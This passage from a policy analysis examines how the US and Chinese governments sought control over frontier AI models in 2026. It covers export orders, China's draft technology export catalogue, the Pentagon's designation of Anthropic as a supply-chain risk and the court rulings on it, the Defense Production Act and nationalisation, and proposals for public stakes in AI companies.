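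### A claim to an asset, or an emergency measure?

Rozenshtein warned that Washington might come to treat frontier models as "national-security assets it can switch on and off". The June order may have been an early claim to models that the United States regards as its own and wants to keep from foreigners. Or officials may have feared a particular danger and, with no law for stopping an unsafe release, used export law because it was the closest law available. The focus on foreigners would then have come from export law rather than the danger itself, since a faulty safeguard fails for users in Chicago as well as Lagos.

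The first exemptions mostly support the safety reading. Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first to regain access, although a government guarding a national asset should worry most about foreigners who work close to the weights, because they could take away a copy or the knowledge of how to make one. However, some of these employees may have been needed to fix the safeguards, which would be a practical reason to readmit them. Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back before Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since a vetted power company is a safer user than an anonymous member of the public.

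But every organisation on the list was American. Glasswing's international partners had to wait, even though foreign banks and electricity networks need defending too. Some of its American partners also had to wait, which suggests that nationality was not the only test. After the order ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the other partners, but it was still coordinating with the government on which of them should get Mythos 5.

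The order's reversal after eighteen days is only limited evidence of the government's motive. The timing is about what one would expect if the government wanted a fault fixed and the company fixed it. However, Anthropic reported that government testers had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they were right about the old ones, the new classifier may have mattered partly because it gave both sides a way to settle the dispute. A government that valued the models as an asset also had reason to lift the order quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry and sent customers elsewhere. It could relax the restriction and still threaten to reimpose it, as China could with its rare earth controls.

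OpenAI's next release is better evidence. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to the article. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were taking part.

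This time officials made a request, which did not have to fit export law, and they did not divide users by nationality. The limits kept out most Americans as well as foreigners. That is easier to explain if officials wanted more time to test the technology than if they mainly wanted to reserve it for Americans. The limits were not very selective, though, and covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including a small one that OpenAI had designed for speed and low cost.

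The OpenAI case also weakens the suspicion that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early in the year. Some suspicion remains because the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, but sent Anthropic an order, with a threat of penalties, three days after Anthropic's launch.

On balance, the safety reading explains the government's behaviour better, but the episode has also given the government more control over developers. OpenAI called its limits a short-term step and did not want them to become the "long-term default", yet it accepted them two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best models offline. Kessler was asked in July whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. No court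 has decided whether BIS may use export law this way, and a developer with a new model to sell may prefer a few weeks' delay to a legal challenge.

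## China's draft export controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of technologies whose export they wanted to control and invited public comment. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, had written privately to one company in June. The Chinese list has 40 entries: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries concern large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user), computing clusters and information processing.

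The entries would join China's existing catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025) explains how the catalogue works. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Companies can freely export everything else, though they have to register the contracts. China first issued the catalogue in 2001 and had revised it four times before the new draft. The 2025 revision removed traditional Chinese building techniques and added methods for making battery cathodes.

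### What the draft would prohibit or restrict

The ministries propose to prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The prohibited group includes large models trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It also includes high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Core data is the most sensitive category in China's Data Security Law of 2021, and covers data that concerns national security or vital parts of the economy.

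For these models, the ban seems to depend more on the training data than on the model's capability. A chatbot trained on public web pages would presumably not be covered, however capable it was. This is the closest any government has come to claiming a model because of the national data in it. The ban also has a practical reason, since users can sometimes get a model to reproduce parts of its training data.

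Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a Chinese machinery industry institute, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that exports of "core" large models are prohibited, while exports of "important" ones are restricted. "Important" is the category below "core" in the data law, so the restricted group may follow the same logic. The restricted group also includes designs for AI chips with stacked components and technology for recognising people by their voices.

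The draft would prohibit the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, but would only restrict the export of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders need to find them too. This distinction is easy to apply to a specialised tool but harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can do both and also writes ordinary software. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that most entries had specific technical thresholds. These should help, but even with a threshold for hacking tools, it would be unclear whether a general model with the same skill counts as one.

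### Three ways to sell a model abroad

In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that an AI company exports restricted technology when it moves that technology from inside China to outside it. Selling access to a model through an API, website, app or online software does not count as exporting it, nor does putting a lightweight version on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad does count.

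Some exports that need a licence would get one automatically, and the ministry says these could go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports them. They include open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources, having chips made abroad, and running a model in the developer's own overseas computing centre. The ministry considers the risk in that last case easier to control, because the weights stay with a Chinese company.

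Suppose a Chinese developer has a large, unreleased model that counts as restricted. A French company wants API access, programmers everywhere want the weights, and a German bank wants the model installed in its own data centre.

| What the developer does | Under the draft rules | Until the final list takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sells API access to the French company | No export licence | Apparently no registration |
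| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence | Registration |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence | Probably registration |
| Installs the model in the German bank's data centre | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse | Registration |

If officials refused the licence for the bank, the developer could still publish the weights, and the bank could download and install them, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The developer would lose the bank's fee, but the model would still leave China. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same gap. To close it, Chinese officials would have to stop the open release too, or put the model in the prohibited group, where an automatic licence would make no sense.

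### Registering before the rules exist

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies from 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, including exports already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and report the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price.

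The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and any other case the ministry specifies. It also applies when a foreign entity comes to own or control technology in China. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said this covers cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology sales.

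Registration gives officials information about a transfer before it happens, but the announcement does not describe it as a request for permission. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and for licensing their models overseas. Two quick, well-publicised registrations by famous companies do not show how officials would treat a less welcome export.

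Public comment closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December 2026. If they have not, the registration duty still applies. A delay of several months would be normal. The ministries consulted on the battery entries in January 2025 and adopted them that July.

### TikTok, Manus and travel limits

China had used the catalogue before in a dispute over an AI company. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August the two ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list. TikTok depends on this technology to choose what each user sees next. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance might need a licence before it could sell.

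No sale took place for more than five years, though American court rulings and a change of president were also major reasons for the delay. In January 2026 a joint venture whose investors include the American software company Oracle took over much of TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent of the venture. Chinese officials had said the deal would involve licensing the algorithm, and the venture planned to retrain it on American users' data. The 2020 listing therefore gave Beijing a say in the terms on which the algorithm left China, but did not keep it there permanently.

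Manus was a harder case because its Chinese founders, who built the AI agent in China, had moved the business to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. It acted under the rules for reviewing foreign investment, which do not require officials to identify a particular technology on an export list.

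Under the October announcement, officials should hear about a similar deal sooner, because a company that moved control of a listed technology to Singapore would have to register the move, long before an American buyer appeared.

Reports of travel limits suggest that officials also worry about losing people. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had asked some employees to hand in their passports. During the review of Manus, the Financial Times reported that two of its founders could not leave China. The government has not published a general rule on these limits, so it is hard to know how many people they affect.

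Travel limits make some sense for a state that wants to keep its lead in a technology, because that lead depends more on the researchers than on any one weights file. But they can also backfire if they lead ambitious researchers to leave early or stay abroad.

### Security, leverage or imitation?

The ministry's official explanation is that hostile groups could use AI-generated malware against power grids, defence systems or government networks. It also says that revising the catalogue is routine. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the revision "does not target any specific country, region or entity". The history of revisions partly supports the claim of routine, but adding 23 AI entries at once is a much bigger change than the one made in 2025.

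The security explanation fits the bans on malware and defence agents well, but the entries on chip design and solar cells less well, even though the ministry mentions military uses of solar technology. Cui, who had commented on the TikTok listing six years earlier, gave Global Times a more commercial reason. He said the catalogue could keep China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries.

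Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the trade truce between China and the United States was, and warned that Washington might retaliate. China published the draft soon after Xi Jinping visited the United States. After the visit, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. The timing is consistent with an attempt to gain leverage. But the AI entries give China rather weak leverage, far weaker than a threat to withhold rare earths, because the United States leads in frontier models and its companies could still download Chinese ones.

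There is better evidence of imitation. The spokesperson said that all the major economies control exports of such technologies and that China had drawn on international practice. The draft also draws the line in much the same place as the AI Diffusion Rule. The draft applies to every destination, whereas a purely retaliatory rule would presumably single out the United States. The case for imitation has limits, because China already had a catalogue and had used it to control an algorithm in 2020, before the United States tried to control weights.

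The ministry promised extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. A state that cared more about strategic value than income would likely make exceptions for friendly countries, but China could also be using them to recruit members.

The desire to keep companies and expertise in China best explains the registration duty. If officials cared only about dangerous capabilities, they would have less reason to ask who controls the firm that owns a technology. The Manus case gave them a concrete reason to ask. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, cautioned that export control does not usually mean an export ban. The draft would let officials intervene, but they may seldom do so.

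### Why let anyone download the best models?

For several months, officials had considered much tighter rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 and involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that the talks covered foreign access to the companies' unreleased models. On openness, the October draft is close to the lighter end of the options discussed.

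Developers kept releasing weights while the draft was pending. In October, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was available to download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In November, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) calls the world's largest open model by parameter count.

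China gives up less by releasing model weights openly than the United States would. Its models trail the best American ones by months, so withholding them would mostly send foreign users to a competitor. Open weights can win over customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers. They also spare Chinese developers some of the computing power needed to serve foreign users, which matters when American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. The developers can still earn money from cloud services, agent platforms and customised versions.

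Open models also give the Chinese government influence abroad. Singapore's national AI programme built Sea-Lion v4, a language model for South-East Asia, on Alibaba's open Qwen model. *中国模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) reports that more foreign AI companies are developing their own models from Chinese weights. Xi called for more open-source AI at the 2026 World AI Conference, and officials present cheap models as a benefit China offers to poorer countries.

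The figures for this influence are large but hard to interpret. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, but one user can download a model many times. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November, or about 17 trillion a day, compared with more than 500 trillion a day within China. The OpenRouter figure leaves out everyone who runs the weights privately, the users who benefit most from open release.

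Releasing models openly reduces a government's leverage. A buyer of rare earths needs another shipment, but someone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can use it indefinitely, whatever Beijing decides. China can still withhold the next model, and users who have built products on the old one would notice within months. An open release would need an automatic licence, so officials would learn of each one and could later end automatic approval without creating a new system. They would have most reason to do so if a Chinese model took the lead or acquired dangerous cyber skills.

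So far, Chinese policy fits poorly with the prediction that home states will restrict transfers early and often. China has claimed the power to control its models, but it has let several generations of its best ones go abroad as free downloads, which was supposed to count against the prediction. One defence is that these models were not quite at the frontier, so the prediction does not strictly apply to them. A better test will come if a Chinese developer overtakes its American rivals and still wants to publish its weights.

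## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the question of nationalisation

The June export order and China's draft both concern who may receive a model. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought with Anthropic over how the military could use a model it already had in use. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to compel the company to supply its models without restrictions, which amounted to claiming an owner's right to direct the company.

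### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

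In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

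Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. No other American company has received this designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

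Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and accused the company of demanding an approval role in operations. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to the restrictions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the military's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

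The evidence does not support the fear of a remote shutdown. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude Gov model, it cannot alter the model, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asks it. In court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The Pentagon's worry about future models is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic shapes each new model's behaviour in training.

### Two laws and two rulings

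Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged him in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
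| Latest known position | The government's appeal against an earlier injunction was open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was open in November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But she doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

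Lin thought it inconsistent to call a company essential to national security one week and a threat to it the next. The Pentagon could reply that a company can be both, because a supplier has the most power over an army that depends on it. This is a reasonable argument for finding a second supplier, but not for forbidding contractors to use Claude in work unrelated to defence.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law covers any manipulation of a product that could stop it working, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch. Katsas answered that the company influences Claude by training each version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" implied deception, like the sabotage listed beside it in the law, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits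 on how customers use its product.

Katsas's argument depends on model weights becoming outdated quickly, because the Pentagon would soon need a new Claude and only Anthropic could train it.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law still stands. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

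### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. It gives the president several powers that could affect an AI developer:

- **Priority orders.** The president can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders.
- **Allocation.** The president can direct materials, services and facilities to national defence. This could include computing power.
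- **Loans and purchases.** The government can lend money, guarantee loans or promise to buy a product, so that companies expand production.

Wilfully disobeying a priority order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so a president could order a model from Anthropic but could not use this power to make a particular researcher work on it. President Biden had already used the Act's information-gathering powers in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

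*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the legal answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities could help either side. If the Pentagon had ordered more of the existing Claude Gov service and wanted it ahead of commercial customers, that would have been a fairly ordinary use of the Act.

An order for the same model without the two restrictions is harder to judge. The government could argue that a power to make a company accept a contract is of little use if the company can set the terms. Anthropic could point to the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. But the department can direct the supplier to accept the order anyway, and a court might not regard the restrictions as regularly established,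 because Anthropic had negotiated special terms with the Pentagon.

The government's position would be weakest if it ordered a model that did not exist yet, because the same rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply. As jhallard points out, officials would struggle to specify the product, because nobody fully understands how a model's safety training affects its other abilities. Forcing a supplier to change a model's answers might also raise free speech questions.

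Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. This probably overstates the Pentagon's immediate demand, because the two restrictions were contract terms and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But if Claude had then refused to help with surveillance, the Pentagon would soon have wanted a different model.

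Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not intended the Act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation, as Lawfare noted, so no court had to decide whether Hegseth could have carried out the threat.

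### What an outright taking would require

The 1950 Act let the president requisition private property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and a court might well decide it does not cover an AI laboratory. A president would probably need a new law to nationalise a developer.

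The main precedent is the steel seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had not authorised the seizure. The government admitted that it had not followed the Defense Production Act's procedure, which it considered too cumbersome for the emergency.

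Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had approved an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes, which put Truman in the weakest position. A president who seized an AI developer by decree would claim that Congress had been silent about AI. The developer would reply that Congress had deliberately let the requisition power expire.

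Even if a law authorised nationalisation, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means its market value. In February Anthropic was worth $380 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026).

Taking a copy of the weights would probably cost the government much less. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would probably owe compensation for copying weights that the developer had kept secret. But the developer would keep the original and its other customers. If officials used the copy only for government work and kept it secret, a court might set the loss at something like a licence fee. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, gives a rough idea of the possible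 size of such a fee.

### Control without ownership

In 2024, AI governance researchers proposed the term "soft nationalisation" for a gradual increase in government control over AI developers through contracts, rules and pressure, with full ownership as a last resort. They were partly answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted that the government would merge the leading developers into something like the Manhattan Project.

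The measures they listed vary in strength. A government could place permanent liaison officers inside a company, require government approval for large training runs, restrict who may buy a model, or direct computing power towards companies that cooperate. It could also go further and appoint directors or executives. The researchers expected officials to combine these measures as security worries grew, because that would avoid the cost of buying the companies and the risk of slowing them down.

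The events of 2026 fit this description fairly well, although the Pentagon did not get what it wanted from Anthropic. Each side could walk away. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of Anthropic's customers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

The dispute also tests the military account, under which a takeover becomes more likely when a developer refuses acceptable terms. The Pentagon considered Anthropic's terms unacceptable during what the D.C. Circuit called "an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government still changed suppliers instead of seizing the company. It might have acted differently if one developer had been far ahead of the rest.

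A threat to one developer can also influence the others. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, other developers may comply without the Pentagon having to repeat the threat.

### Should the public own the developers?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) make a conditional case for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that frontier developers may never be reliably profitable, because their models lose value quickly and free alternatives are nearly as good. But many people find the models useful, so the public would lose something if the companies collapsed.

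Schneier and Sanders propose splitting the companies in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more transparent, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data, and they think the government could save energy by avoiding rival training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

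Schneier and Sanders want a takeover after investors have given up, whereas states usually nationalised oil during a boom. Waiting would also lower the price. At Anthropic's February valuation, buying that one company would have cost nearly twice the $200 billion that they say Congress manages in research and development each year.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes both full government ownership and smaller public stakes. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition is how people discover which technologies and business models work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. He would deal with AI's harms through general regulation and broad taxes.

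In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had rejected a rescue. He wrote on X that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. His argument holds if a single badly run company fails, but it isn't a reply to Schneier and Sanders if the whole business proves unprofitable, because the competitors would be failing too.

The Pentagon dispute gives Thierer some support. A publicly owned Anthropic could not have refused Hegseth unless Congress had written the two restrictions into law. Schneier and Sanders want Congress to oversee the laboratories, but their plan would still remove a private company's ability to say no.

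### Would the researchers stay?

In the numerical example of a seized model, most of the lost value came from successors that nobody built. jhallard imagines how this could happen even without a formal seizure. In this scenario, the government obtains an existing model, finds that it refuses some military tasks, and compels the developer to retrain it. Senior safety researchers resign, managers spend months reorganising their teams, and investors become nervous. By the time the government rescues the company in return for board seats, competitors are ahead.

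Every step in this story goes badly for the government, so it shows a risk rather than a likely course of events. But some of its assumptions are sound. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and jhallard says many leading researchers are already rich. Money does not guarantee good results either. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up with the leading American developers when jhallard wrote.

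One reply is that a government could make leaving less attractive. Researchers who leave classified work can't legally take it to a competitor, though a security clearance doesn't oblige them to stay. The government could also match private pay to some extent by employing researchers through contractors, as it does at laboratories such as Los Alamos, where most staff are not on civil service salaries. In a war, many researchers might want to help, as physicists did in the 1940s.

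Each of these has a drawback. Clearances would exclude many foreign employees, and secrecy would make it harder for teams to share results. Schneier and Sanders want civil service pay and accept that dissatisfied staff will leave. Yet jhallard estimates that the best researchers may earn fifty times as much as good ones, so the pay cut would be largest for the people who are hardest to replace. The reply is fairly convincing for a war that researchers support, but much less so for a peacetime dispute over surveillance.

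The objection would also weaken if AI systems took over more of the research. A government that held the weights and the computing power could then build a successor with fewer willing people.

### What the government has built since

The government has mostly acquired access and influence. A memorandum Hegseth issued in January requires Pentagon contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". The voluntary framework in the June executive order and Anthropic's later commitments add early access to new models. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by the spring, while the government was defending its ban on the company.

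The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force can coordinate agencies and press companies to cooperate, but it does not own any weights. After the steel case, a president also cannot give it the power to seize property if Congress has withheld that power.

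Officials have also discussed taking shares in developers, which would be a more direct ownership claim. Among the measures already in place, the "any lawful use" clause comes closest to a claim on the weights. If the Pentagon runs a model on its own systems and the developer can neither limit its lawful uses nor switch it off, the Pentagon has much of an owner's control over that version, though it cannot sell the model or keep it from other customers.

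## Proposals for public stakes in American AI companies

In June 2026, the idea of a public stake in American AI companies won support from both the left and the right. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. President Trump said the government might take shares. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported on 2 July that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5 per cent stake.

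### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments. The bill would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This training threshold is a tenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's.

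The tax would therefore apply to chipmakers such as Nvidia and owners of data centres, as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations. Google would find this hard, because its search engine relies on its AI models.

Companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the Treasury. An investor with 10 of the original shares would then own 5 per cent of the company instead of 10.

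Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but any later issue of shares, including shares for employees, would trigger it again (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, with the government and the private shareholders owning $50 billion each. The company then raises $10 billion by selling new shares, and the government gets the same number free. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the government still owns half, or $55 billion. The new investors' shares must be worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before the sale.

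That would heavily burden companies that constantly need new money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

The bill would give the government a say in how the companies are run as well as a share of any windfall. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares and choose directors for each company's board. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. With half the votes, the government could block most decisions but could not pass one that all the private owners opposed.

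In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that developers built their models from generations of books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He considers this accumulated knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil" and concludes that the public should share in the wealth it generates.

One difficulty with the oil comparison is that a barrel of oil is gone once a company sells it, whereas a book remains after a developer trains a model on it. Sanders could reply that a songwriter may still lose work to a model that learned from her songs. That is an argument for compensating songwriters, but it does not obviously justify an equal payment to every American. It is also a weak reason for taking half of a robotics company or a chipmaker, which may not have used any songs.

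### Could the fund pay $1,000 a person?

Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill authorises paying out 5 per cent of the fund a year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of roughly 340 million people before running costs.

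The sums are right, but the source of the cash is unclear. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

The private owners of the other half would also receive dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $680 billion a year for the public to get $340 billion. On average, large American companies pay out a little over 1 per cent of their market value each year. At 1.2 per cent, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $247 a person. Congress would have to approve the spending, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

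### OpenAI's 5 per cent

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his plan. In April, OpenAI had also published a plan for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI.

Deutscher reports that OpenAI's latest funding round values the company at $1.25 trillion. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each American. The value of such a stake can rise or fall quickly. In February it would have been $36.5 billion, based on the $730 billion valuation in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which excluded the new investment.

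The annual income depends on how much OpenAI pays out. The table shows four possibilities, again for 340 million people. The second uses OpenAI's reported annualised revenue of $50 billion and assumes a 20 per cent profit margin, which OpenAI does not have.

| Assumption | Public income a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays no dividend | $0 | $0 |
| It makes a 20% profit on $50 billion of revenue and pays out half | $250 million | $0.74 |
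| It pays a dividend of 1.2% of its value | $750 million | $2.21 |
| The public receives 5% of the stake's value, as in the Sanders bill | $3.1 billion | $9.19 |

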